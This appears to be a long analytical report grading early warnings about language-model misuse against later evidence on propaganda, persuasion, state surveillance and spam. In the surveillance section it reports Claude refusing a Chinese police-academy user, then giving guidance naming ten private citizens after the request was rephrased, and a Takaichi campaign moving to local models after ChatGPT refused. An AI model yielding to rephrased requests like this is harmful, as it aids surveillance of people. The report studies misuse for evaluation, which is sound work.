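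*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used kappa in a task similar to grading early warnings. It checked whether the companies behind 1,901 AI incidents had already told investors about the type of risk involved. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, sorted the incidents. Opus reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human on a sample of 100. The two models agreed with each other more on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90) than on which organisation had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). Two models from one developer may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence of accuracy than Opus's agreement with the human.

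A single grader graded the 24 early claims, so there is no kappa to measure agreement between graders. Instead, this report gives the evidence for each grade and the point on which a second grader could reasonably disagree.

### From grades to totals

The hit rate is the share of predicted harms that occurred:

hit rate = claims that came true / claims that someone can judge

Claims graded "borne out" or "borne out late" count as having come true, and lateness is reported separately. Claims graded "partly borne out" could be counted either way, so there is a low figure that excludes them from the claims that came true and a high figure that includes them.

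A high hit rate is easy to get by predicting only safe things. Recall runs the other way. It starts from the harms that occurred and asks how many of them the early documents had predicted:

recall = harms that occurred and that a document had foreseen / all harms that occurred

An author who lists every conceivable harm gets perfect recall and probably a terrible hit rate, so neither figure means much alone.

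Calculating recall requires a coverage label for each harm that occurred. A harm was *foreseen* if a document named it and explained who might cause it or how. It was *mentioned in passing* if it appeared only in a list or a single clause. It was *excluded by scope* if the document explicitly left that kind of harm to others, as the 2018 report did with mass unemployment. Otherwise it was *absent*.

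A grader should leave out the excluded harms when judging whether the authors did their job well, but count them when judging whether the documents would have prepared a reader for what came. Counting them will give a lower figure.

Recall also depends heavily on how finely the grader divides up harms. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted risks into 24 types and found that companies had disclosed the right type beforehand in about 45% of incidents. In 50% of incidents, the company disclosed the type neither before nor after. The share with no matching disclosure fell to 42% when they used seven broad categories, and to 26% when they counted a warning about any AI harm as a match. Loose enough matching can make almost any forecaster look prescient, so a harm counts as foreseen only if a prediction matches both the kind of damage and roughly how it came about.

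A single total can also hide large differences between types of incident. In the same study, companies had covered the type of risk in 67% of the incidents where a system failed or was attacked, but in only 2% of those that damaged things like public information or democratic processes.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) also compares predicted and actual harms. It extracts risks from 64,116 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, and compares them with researchers' lists and recorded incidents. According to Allmendinger and colleagues' summary of the result, both developers and researchers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation. The 2018–2020 documents discussed fraud frequently, so they at least covered a risk that many others neglected.

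### Where the evidence of harm comes from

No single source records all the harm language models have done to people. The two main public databases are the AI Incident Database, built from reports that volunteers submit, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a much smaller collection of 68 harmful chatbot conversations, selected from a review of more than 700 incidents. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI risks, with contributions from over 100 experts.

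| Source | Good for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Individual cases that human editors have checked | Depends on what volunteers happen to notice, mostly in the news |
| OECD monitor | Breadth | Duplicates, and articles about general trends |
| Laboratories' misuse reports | Deliberate misuse that leaves no public trace | Each covers one company's models, and the company picks the cases |
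| Crime statistics | Numbers of reported offences and losses | Victims often can't tell whether a fraudster used a model |
| Court records | Detailed evidence that an opponent has tested | Needs a claimant who can sue; slow; a settlement leaves no finding |
| Surveys | Common or private harms that nobody reports as an event | Depends on people's memory and on what they choose to admit |
| RealHarm | The actual words of a failed conversation | Covers only harm to the business running the chatbot, and only published transcripts |
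| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Expert weighing of research on misuse, malfunctions and wider effects | Leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment |

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. Much of the difference comes from how the two databases collect incidents. The OECD's software gathers clusters of news articles and uses language models to sort them. It works in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after others about the same event can become a second incident. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions, and 123 named contributors sent in 84% of them.

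*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that one of those contributors stopped looking for more articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. So the number of articles filed under an incident is not a good guide to how much attention it got, let alone how serious it was.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the databases don't agree on what an incident is. The AI Incident Database includes near misses. The OECD monitor classifies events that could plausibly have led to harm as hazards, separate from incidents. AIAAIC requires a sudden event that becomes public, which seems to rule out gradual harms.

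Misuse reports from the laboratories cover what news reports can't, because only the company can see what its customers type. But the logs stay inside the company, and until that changes outsiders can't do their own analysis, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described two groups, apparently from China, that had also used or tried to use another American laboratory's models. OpenAI could expose only "some of their activities". A year later, OpenAI banned accounts whose owners were posing as a dating agency, law firms and US officials, as reported in Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). Such a ban is good evidence that somebody tried a scam with a language model, but it isn't evidence that anybody lost money.

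Claims about harm are particularly hard to grade. Bengio and colleagues considered the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but found limited systematic data on how common and how severe it is. The grade can also depend on the choice of source. Nearly 90% of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed mainly damaged a company's reputation, which they attributed partly to their reliance on failures that had become public.

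### Reporting bias and missing denominators

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm and recognise that AI played a part. A record has to survive and reach a person who will report it. Then the report has to be picked up for the database and judged relevant. A shocking answer from an American chatbot gets through easily if it goes viral, but a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country probably doesn't, even if it hurts far more people.

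Slow harms are undercounted for the same reason. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, probably undercounts emotional dependency and subtle persuasion, since these rarely produce a single event that anyone would report. Its accounts also come only from journalists, litigants, regulators and platforms, not from the children themselves. A grader who relied on incident databases would therefore find that warnings of sudden, dramatic harms came true more often than warnings of gradual ones, even if they hadn't.

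Counts of incidents also lack a denominator, the number of times the harm could have happened. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide and self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. So the number of bad conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7, but their share of the total fell from 60% to about a third. These figures are rough because the calculation applies OpenAI's data on ChatGPT to every company's chatbots.

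The databases' figures for the same two years vary more widely. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but three of the twelve were broad accounts covering many people or chatbots, including a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Counting every case in the entries raises the total from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, and nearly all of that rise comes from two of the three broad accounts. The OECD monitor had 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories leaves 1 case for 2024 and 4 for 2025.

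Most of the early warnings were about deliberate misuse, which is even harder to measure. Attackers don't announce themselves and most failed attacks go unreported, so Mengesha and colleagues could not say whether AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams were becoming more harmful per attempt. A grader can use a few well-documented incidents to establish that people used a model in a certain way, but needs surveys, platform data or some other overall measure to judge how common the use was or whether things got worse.

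### Hindsight, hidden harm and warnings that worked

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. A grader with this bias reads a vague sentence as if its author had meant exactly what later happened. Two passages in Kokotajlo's essay are a good test for this bias. He wrote that AI models would work in "bureaucracies", meaning several copies that call on one another and review one another's work, so it seems fair to count today's teams of AI agents as a hit. He also imagined a religious coalition building its own internet. A generous reader might count Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as close enough, but Kokotajlo didn't, because many left-wing users stayed.

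Hindsight bias can also affect which sentences a grader picks out of a hundred-page report. Listing the claims and writing the grading rules before looking up any outcomes helps only somewhat, because anyone doing this in 2026 already knows about ChatGPT.

Undetected harm, by contrast, makes warnings look less accurate than they were. Some misusers hide their use of AI. According to IT Brew (2025), OpenAI found people removing em-dashes from their text by hand before publishing it, because readers take them as a sign of AI. Skilled groups are presumably better at hiding than amateurs, and Solaiman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that OpenAI couldn't devote significant resources to fighting state-backed groups and that governments and specialist firms were better equipped. So finding no evidence of misuse is a stronger reason to doubt a warning about amateurs on public forums than one about intelligence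 agencies. A warning is therefore graded "not borne out" only if somebody was in a position to notice the harm, and "cannot be judged" if nobody was.

A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts, and the 2018 report's forecasts applied only if adequate defences were lacking. OpenAI built some defences with its own warnings in mind. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), a review of its first two years of selling access to GPT-3, describes rules and monitoring that initially targeted the risks researchers had anticipated, such as misleading political content. If customers produced little such content, the warnings may be part of the reason.

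But precautions don't excuse every failed prediction. In response to the warnings, OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 would write at a time, because people running influence operations had often written long misleading articles by hand. When OpenAI ran a pilot study of longer texts, it found that such limits had little effect on violations, so the precaution seems to have prevented very little. Holding back GPT-2 may even have backfired. Clark suspects that it spurred other researchers to build and release copies to "prove us wrong".

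A fair test is to check for the harm where the precaution was missing, such as in models that anyone can download and run without supervision. If the harm is common there and rare elsewhere, the precaution probably worked, and the claim is graded "cannot be judged". If the harm is rare in both places, the prediction was wrong.

### Claim 13 from start to finish

Claim 13 is OpenAI's reassurance that people with little or moderate skill were not yet much of a threat. In the November 2019 release report, Solaiman and colleagues saw "minimal immediate risk" of moderately skilled people building a fully integrated malicious application. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues still called the threat from both groups "not immediate" unless models became much more reliable, and reported "no successful deployments" since the spring of 2019.

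That last phrase suggests a rule for grading the claim. The claim fails if, within the time limit, people in either group used a language model for a harmful purpose and its output reached real targets. Misuse that came only after models had become much more reliable doesn't count against the claim, because the authors had allowed for that.

"Immediate" has to mean something shorter than the five-year default. Allowing one year from the GPT-3 paper sets the deadline at May 2021, and grading again with a deadline of May 2022 tests whether the choice of one year affects the result.

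The main evidence comes from OpenAI's own review. By March 2022, OpenAI had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. It had expected political disinformation to be prominent, but the examples it gave included spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. Neither seems to be the work of a foreign intelligence service. But OpenAI didn't say when these cases occurred, how skilled the people were, or how much of the spam reached anyone before it intervened. It also gave customers access gradually, so few unskilled people could use GPT-3 in the first year.

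The claim looks borne out under the one-year limit, since no case with a date shows a successful deployment by May 2021. It looks weaker under the two-year limit. The part about moderately skilled people building a complete malicious tool still holds, because OpenAI reported nothing of the kind, but the part about unskilled people is doubtful, because hundreds of misusers in under two years is a lot for a product with a waiting list. The grade is *partly borne out*. Another grader could choose "borne out" because OpenAI stopped these people, or "cannot be judged" because OpenAI gave no dates.

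It would be nice to have a number as well. The usual measure for forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

In the Brier score formula, N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher score would have done better by always saying 50%. The formula can't be applied directly to the early warnings because they included no probabilities to use for pᵢ.

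A grader can read the words as a range of probabilities and score both ends. Suppose "not immediate" meant a 5% to 30% chance of a successful deployment within the year. If none happened, the scores are 0.0025 and 0.09, both far better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get. If one did happen, they are 0.90 and 0.49, both much worse. The vague wording therefore doesn't change the verdict here. The verdict does depend on whether there was a successful deployment, which OpenAI's review leaves unclear.

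The same method works for only some words. The ranges below are guesses at how a reasonable reader would interpret the words.

| Wording | Range | Score if it happened | Score if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not immediate" | 5–30% | 0.90 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| "Expect", "likely" | 55–90% | 0.20 to 0.01 | 0.30 to 0.81 |
| "Could", "may", "imagine" | 5–60% | 0.90 to 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.36 |

A forecast gets a better Brier score than a 50% guess when its probability is less than 0.5 away from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a word's range of meanings stays on one side of 50%, we can tell whether the forecast beat that guess without knowing the exact probability. "Could" covers probabilities on both sides of 50%. If the event happened, an author who meant 60% did better than the guess and one who meant 5% did much worse, and we can't tell from the word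 which was meant. Twelve of the 24 claims have wording like this, so the Brier score can't separate good forecasts from bad ones for half the list, whether or not the events happened.

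## Disinformation, influence campaigns and state surveillance

Disinformation got more attention than any other danger in the early warnings. Most press headlines about GPT-2 focused on it, and OpenAI prepared for it more carefully than for any other misuse. Eight of the 24 claims concern propaganda or state surveillance. Two of these are about harm, and the other six are about capability or adoption.

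### What readers believed and what software could detect

OpenAI's main evidence that GPT-2 could write believable propaganda came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University. They gave the first one or two paragraphs of a New York Times article to three versions of GPT-2 and had each write 20 continuations. Then they picked the three or four most readable from each set. Solaiman and colleagues reported that people found the chosen stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The figure was around 75% for the two larger versions, statistically similar to the figure for real Times articles.

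Picking the best few of 20 stories makes the model's output look better than it usually is. This is a fair way to test what a propagandist with time to choose could produce, but not one who wants a thousand stories a day. So Kreps and McCain ran a follow-up without hand-picking, in which a script screened out stories with common faults such as stray advertising. Readers rated each story's clarity, accuracy and believability, which together made up the credibility score that OpenAI cited when it released the full model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of ten, and the two larger versions scored 6.72 and 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the model's size, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19.

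The readers' comments help explain the small gap. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Larger models were mainly more accurate, and accuracy mattered less to readers than believability.

A credible story doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2022), the published version of this work by Kreps, McCain and Miles Brundage, reported that the generated stories did little to change readers' views on policy. The 2019 paper that introduced Grover, a fake-news model, had a somewhat more worrying result. Readers rated human-written propaganda 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and 2.42 after Grover had rewritten it.

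Readers in the GPT-3 test did little better than chance at telling generated news from real news. But tools and practice help. Solaiman and colleagues described a program called GLTR that highlights the words a language model gives a low probability. It raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. In 2025, Jenna Russell and colleagues found that five people who often used chatbots for writing misjudged only one of 300 articles when they decided by majority vote.

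Software detection looked better in tests, but OpenAI considered even the 95% accuracy of its 2019 detector too low to rely on alone. At that accuracy, most flags can be false when machine-written text is rare. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 posts are machine-written and that the detector is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds. It flags 950 of the 1,000 machine-written posts, but also 4,950 of the 99,000 human ones, so about five out of six flags are false. This problem didn't show up in the laboratory test because half of the texts were machine-written.

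The accuracy also depended on conditions that an attacker controls. A detector trained on text produced with one way of choosing words could drop to about chance on text produced with another. Short texts were harder too, and accuracy only passed 90% at around 70 words. As OpenAI had expected, detection got harder as models grew. In January 2023 OpenAI released a new detector that caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, then withdrew it six months later. (Schools had bought similar tools to check essays, with similar trouble.)

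### From no evidence to the 2024 elections

In November 2019 OpenAI still saw no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused, although Solaiman and colleagues had found a few explicit public plans to misuse it. They also noted that hobbyists had built GPT-2 bots for Reddit and Discord, where some malicious groups organise.

By March 2022 OpenAI had nearly two years of experience with customers, and the misuse it saw often differed from what it had feared most. Its limits on the length of GPT-3's output had barely reduced violations, and it came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk. This was a useful correction, because short comments are easy to produce and hard for a detector to judge, and they can make an unpopular opinion look popular.

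OpenAI then wrote a more careful forecast with researchers at Georgetown and Stanford. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) grew out of a workshop with 30 experts in 2021. It predicted changes in three things:

- *Actors.* More groups would be able to afford propaganda, and firms selling it for hire would become more important.
- *Behaviour.* Campaigns would grow and existing tactics would get cheaper. New tactics might appear, such as chatbots that argue with people one at a time.
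- *Content.* Messages would read more like the work of a local person, and would be harder to trace because operators would no longer paste the same text everywhere.

Evidence began to appear around the time of the forecast. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University found 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts, many of them promoting dubious cryptocurrency sites. They identified the accounts from chatbot refusals that the accounts had posted. In September 2023 DCWeekly, a news site with ties to Russia, began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles, and it sometimes published its instructions to the model by mistake. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues compared the site before and after the change. After it adopted GPT-3, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found the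 new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

That is one of the few measurements of uplift from a real campaign. The gain was in quantity, with no loss of quality.

*Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI's first detailed account of such campaigns, found that the company's services had not significantly increased any operation's audience. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that the operators all mixed AI-generated text with human writing.

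Many people had been waiting for the 2024 elections as a test of the warnings about AI disinformation. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Its final report, *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), found no evidence that such material had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election, but said there was very little data on how AI content affects voters.

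In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections that *Wired* had collected. They judged that half involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

These studies are decent evidence that AI did not swing the 2024 elections. They are weaker evidence about language models in particular, because both relied on cases that somebody had noticed. Machine-written comments under news stories usually aren't noticed and checked the way a faked recording of a candidate is.

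### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

By mid-2025, OpenAI's misuse reports regularly covered influence operations. Its June report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes at least five, including "High Five" and "Uncle Spam". One Chinese operation, "Sneer Review", wrote comments in English, Chinese and Urdu for TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that it often wrote both a post and the replies to it, apparently to fake a conversation. It both praised and criticized the closure of the American aid agency USAID.

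Operators also moved between companies' models. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an actor OpenAI had already banned to a campaign exposed by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine further influence operations aimed at audiences on six continents. Those behind them included governments, state media, commercial firms and an opposition movement in exile.

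Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (a single community on one platform) to 6. A 4 means a campaign has reached mainstream media. The scale measures how far the material spread, not whether anybody believed it.

| Campaign | What the operators used AI for | Route to an audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency, clients unknown | 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | About 70 fake news sites and more than 300 fake X accounts | 2 |
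| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Voter targeting, fake news, false dossiers | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Russian "Rybar" network | Posts and batches of comments | X and Telegram accounts, many with large followings | High 3 |
| Supporters of an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | Articles and comments | Fake Facebook pages, some regional news sites | Low 4 |
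| Russian-origin campaign in Africa | Commentary by an invented academic, "Dr Manuel Godsin" | African news sites | Low 4 |
| Russian-run campaign in the Central African Republic | Scripts, staff contracts, forged documents | A local radio station | 4 |
| Iranian "Bogus Bylines" | Polished articles, pitches to editors, comments | About a dozen real online outlets | 4 |
| Russian "Dark Clark" | Fake leaks, scripts for fake audio, internal reports | A front research centre with real staff | 5 |

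The last two come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. "Dark Clark" set up a Social Research Center in Latin America under an invented leader, Mia Clark. Its staff apparently didn't know they worked for Russians, and they wrote most of its output themselves. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the operators used ChatGPT to report to their bosses. Those reports, which discussed wages, hiring and firing, persuaded OpenAI that the group controlled the centre.

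During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released fake audio of a supposed water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). In another fake clip, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. Johnson described the two October campaigns as the first high-impact ones OpenAI had reported, although OpenAI had rated two others a low 4 in February.

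The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles about the war between the United States and Iran. One of the outlets that ran them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The comments the operators generated for social media got few likes or replies. OpenAI was most struck by how closely both the Iranian and Russian campaigns "resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Russian operators had used front organisations more than once. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described accounts promoting a self-styled "expert community" in Israel.

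The 2023 forecast looks accurate against this list, particularly on propaganda for hire. The French agency changed its politics to suit whoever was paying, and the Istanbul firm behind the Malaysian platform advertised a "military-grade" political operations system. The prediction about traceability was less accurate, since the French agency's sites attracted suspicion when they published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

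### Grades for the propaganda claims

The claims from OpenAI's February 2019 post had to come true by February 2024, so the Twitter accounts and DCWeekly matter more in grading them than the larger campaigns that followed. Claim 12 had to be true already in 2019.

| No. | Claim | Grade | Deciding evidence | How another grader could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Voters in swing districts receive personalised disinformation | Partly borne out | The Malaysian platform targeted voters in all 222 constituencies by race, religion and attitude to royalty | "Not borne out", because it targeted groups and not individuals, and no real audience is known |
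| 5 | Floods of automated content make real information hard to find | Cannot be judged | Chinese police described flooding critics' conversations, but nobody has shown that models wrote the flood | "Partly borne out", on the strength of one dissident whose account fakes had buried in search results |
| 8 | People generate misleading news articles | Borne out | DCWeekly, from September 2023 | Little room |
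| 10 | People automate abusive or faked social media posts | Borne out | The 1,140 Twitter accounts of 2023 | "Borne out late", if only a report from the model's supplier counts |
| 12 | Generated media make disinformation cheaper | Partly borne out | Unselected GPT-2 stories scored 6.91 in 2019, but no known campaign had become cheaper by then | "Borne out", if cheaper text is enough |
| 16 | People find machine-written text harder to recognise | Borne out | The GPT-3 test of 2020 | "Partly", because practised readers still do well |
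| 20 | Malicious groups take more interest once models are consistent and steerable | Borne out | Individuals, firms and states all appear in the reports of 2024 to 2026 | "Cannot be judged", since access and monitoring grew over the same years |

The table contains no evidence that a population changed its mind. The 2018–2020 documents never predicted this, so it doesn't lower their grades. But readers of the headlines expected it, and the low cost of producing text was supposed to be the reason for worry.

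### Did the cost of writing ever matter?

Nimmo's explanation for the small effects is that propagandists lacked ways to put text in front of people "in a way that seems credible". A trusting audience was hard to buy, whereas troll farms could always hire cheap writers to produce the text.

The best evidence that a tweet's reach depends more on the account's following than on the writing is close to a natural experiment. A user in the Rybar network had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts. One, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views, while another, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. ChatGPT wrote both from the same prompt, so the writing can't explain much of the difference. The test is imperfect because the tweets weren't identical. Views also differed about 2,600-fold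 and followers only about 700-fold, so something besides followers played a part.

The table of campaigns shows the same pattern. The two that built their own audiences from fake sites and accounts stayed at 2, despite publishing thousands of articles. Those that used the existing audience of a newspaper or radio station reached 4 or more. Anthropic likewise found that the widest real reach came through state media, which already had listeners before Claude made it possible for one staff member to do the work of several.

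The sample may be biased towards failure. Anthropic often catches a campaign while its operators are still building it, and can't see what happens once the material is online. If it bans a network in its second month, the network's tiny audience is poor evidence of what the network might have achieved. Most of the nine operations might have had little effect because Anthropic stopped them.

One case at least partly avoids the objection. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The campaign seems to have gone ahead anyway, in a police effort that ran Chinese models on its own computers, where no American company could cut it off. It still drew little engagement. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on the campaign's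 YouTube channel had more than four. The same user recorded over 50,000 posts by the police unit across Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

The user reported that social media companies still removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. So removing the model company's safeguards wasn't enough to make the campaign succeed, but nobody knows how it would have done on a platform that didn't try to remove such accounts.

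The harder objection is that real effects could be too small to detect. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters into a conversation with a disguised chatbot, and 4% of those voters change their vote. The total shift is 0.02 × 0.04, or 0.08% of the vote. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it could not detect this shift, yet 0.08% is enough to decide a very close election. A finding of "no measurable effect" is therefore compatible with a small effect or none, but it largely rules out the mass persuasion that many people feared in 2019.

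### How persuasive the models are

In laboratory experiments, researchers pay people to read or listen, which removes the problem of distribution. The experiments therefore measure what a model could do if a propagandist already had an audience.

Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested GPT-3 against real propaganda in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took articles from covert campaigns, mostly Russian and Iranian, and had GPT-3 write others on the same themes. Among the 8,221 Americans in the study, 24.4% of those who read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original articles and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's. So a model from 2020 raised agreement by about five-sixths as much as professional propagandists did. When a person edited the instructions or threw out bad articles, the difference disappeared.

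In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. A conversation changed opinions roughly 40% to 50% more than a written message from the same model, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use many facts and pieces of evidence also helped. The more persuasive versions also made more false statements.

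Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point. This is evidence against the popular fear, and the assumption behind claim 4, that a message for each voter would work much better than one for everybody.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters in real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around ten points.

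These effects are large for political persuasion, where one point is a good result for a television advertisement. They are also the strongest reason to think the harm may be delayed rather than absent. Participants in each experiment had agreed to spend several minutes discussing politics with a machine, which people don't do with a stranger's bot on X, but many people already talk to ChatGPT. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot could use it to persuade people without needing fake accounts or a radio station. The early documents described propagandists using models to write messages, but none clearly described influence through a chatbot that people consult for information.

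This remains a possibility, and we can't tell from the experiments how likely it is. If someone did it subtly, the effects would again be small and hard to detect from outside.

### State surveillance

The early argument about surveillance, like the one about disinformation, was about labour, but it has held up much better for surveillance. Language models can cheaply read data that governments couldn't pay people to go through, and police, unlike propagandists, don't need to attract an audience.

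Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Chinese office that collects intelligence on religious groups. This work once needed many teams of analysts, but by 2026 one office was using an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong. Each file followed a template with a section for "grab handles", facts that officials could use as leverage over the person.

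Other cases replaced different kinds of skilled worker:

- A China-aligned operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to approach possible informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur fighters. Claude wrote in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in.
- An Iranian unit ran an analysis of 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Another unit had Claude help to build a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected people's identities from social networks.
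- In Mali, a single consultant used Claude as the engineering staff for Lakana 360, a system that monitors around 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. The consultant had the check removed from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number.

Claude refused some of the worst requests, but not reliably. It turned down one request from a user connected to a Chinese police academy, but the user rephrased it and got guidance that named ten private citizens for what the police call "control", which can mean close monitoring or a coercive interview. This closely resembles the story in the 2018 report, in which software flags a man to the police for his angry posts.

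Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, argued that AI was making surveillance cheaper but not much changing whom governments target. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported that none of this surveillance needed the best models. Bans had limited effect because some operators moved to open models. Mali's system runs on local models, so closing the consultant's account did not affect the finished system.

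The harm is harder to establish than the use. Anthropic could see names going into a file, but not what the police did next. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented detentions and abductions by Mali's security services, but nobody has publicly linked a particular case to Lakana 360.

The Chinese police campaign that targeted Takaichi comes closer, because its usual victims were dissidents. Its operators claimed to have posted abuse at the critic Hui Bo, goaded him into replying, and filed thousands of complaints about the replies. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted his account and that a search for his name brought up impostors. It couldn't confirm that the complaints were the cause, or that AI made much difference to a unit with hundreds of staff. The case also shows a weakness in the Breakout Scale, because a campaign to frighten one person can succeed even if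 nobody else sees it.

Claim 6, that states automate surveillance and use it to suppress dissent, is therefore *partly borne out*. Models able to sort political posts existed before the February 2023 limit, and police and intelligence agencies in several countries have since used them for that purpose, but no one has been shown to have come to harm because of a language model. A grader who counts every kind of AI could easily justify *borne out*. In 2019 Human Rights Watch showed that a police system in Xinjiang was already combining data from many sources to flag people for investigation, and that some of them were detained.

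## Spam, fraud and impersonation

Fraud leaves better records than propaganda does, because successful fraudsters take money and some victims report the loss. The early documents predicted that people would automate spam and phishing (claim 11), impersonate others online (claim 9), tailor more of their phishing to each target (claim 1) and use chatbots to win victims' trust through long conversations (claim 2). OpenAI also warned that an easy public interface would let unskilled people misuse models (claim 14), and fraud is a good test of that warning.

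### OpenAI's short-term reassurance

OpenAI paired these warnings with the reassurance in claim 13. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had found discussion of spam and phishing but no code. OpenAI still called the threat from less skilled groups "not immediate" in 2020.

The evidence on phishing supports OpenAI's claim more strongly than the overall grade of "partly borne out" suggests. In a 2023 trial described below, even GPT-4 wrote emails that did much worse than those written with an expert's method. GPT-3 was a far weaker model, so it probably had little to offer a competent fraudster in 2020. The reassurance covered only the next year or so, and the long-term warning has to be judged by what happened after models improved.

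### AkiraBot

The best-documented spam case is AkiraBot, a program that posts advertisements in the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites. In *AkiraBot*, the security company SentinelOne analyzed the program's code and logs and found that it had targeted more than 400,000 websites since September 2024 and successfully spammed at least 80,000. The program advertised a service that promised better search rankings for about $30 a month, which 404 Media called a scam in *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web With SEO Spam*.

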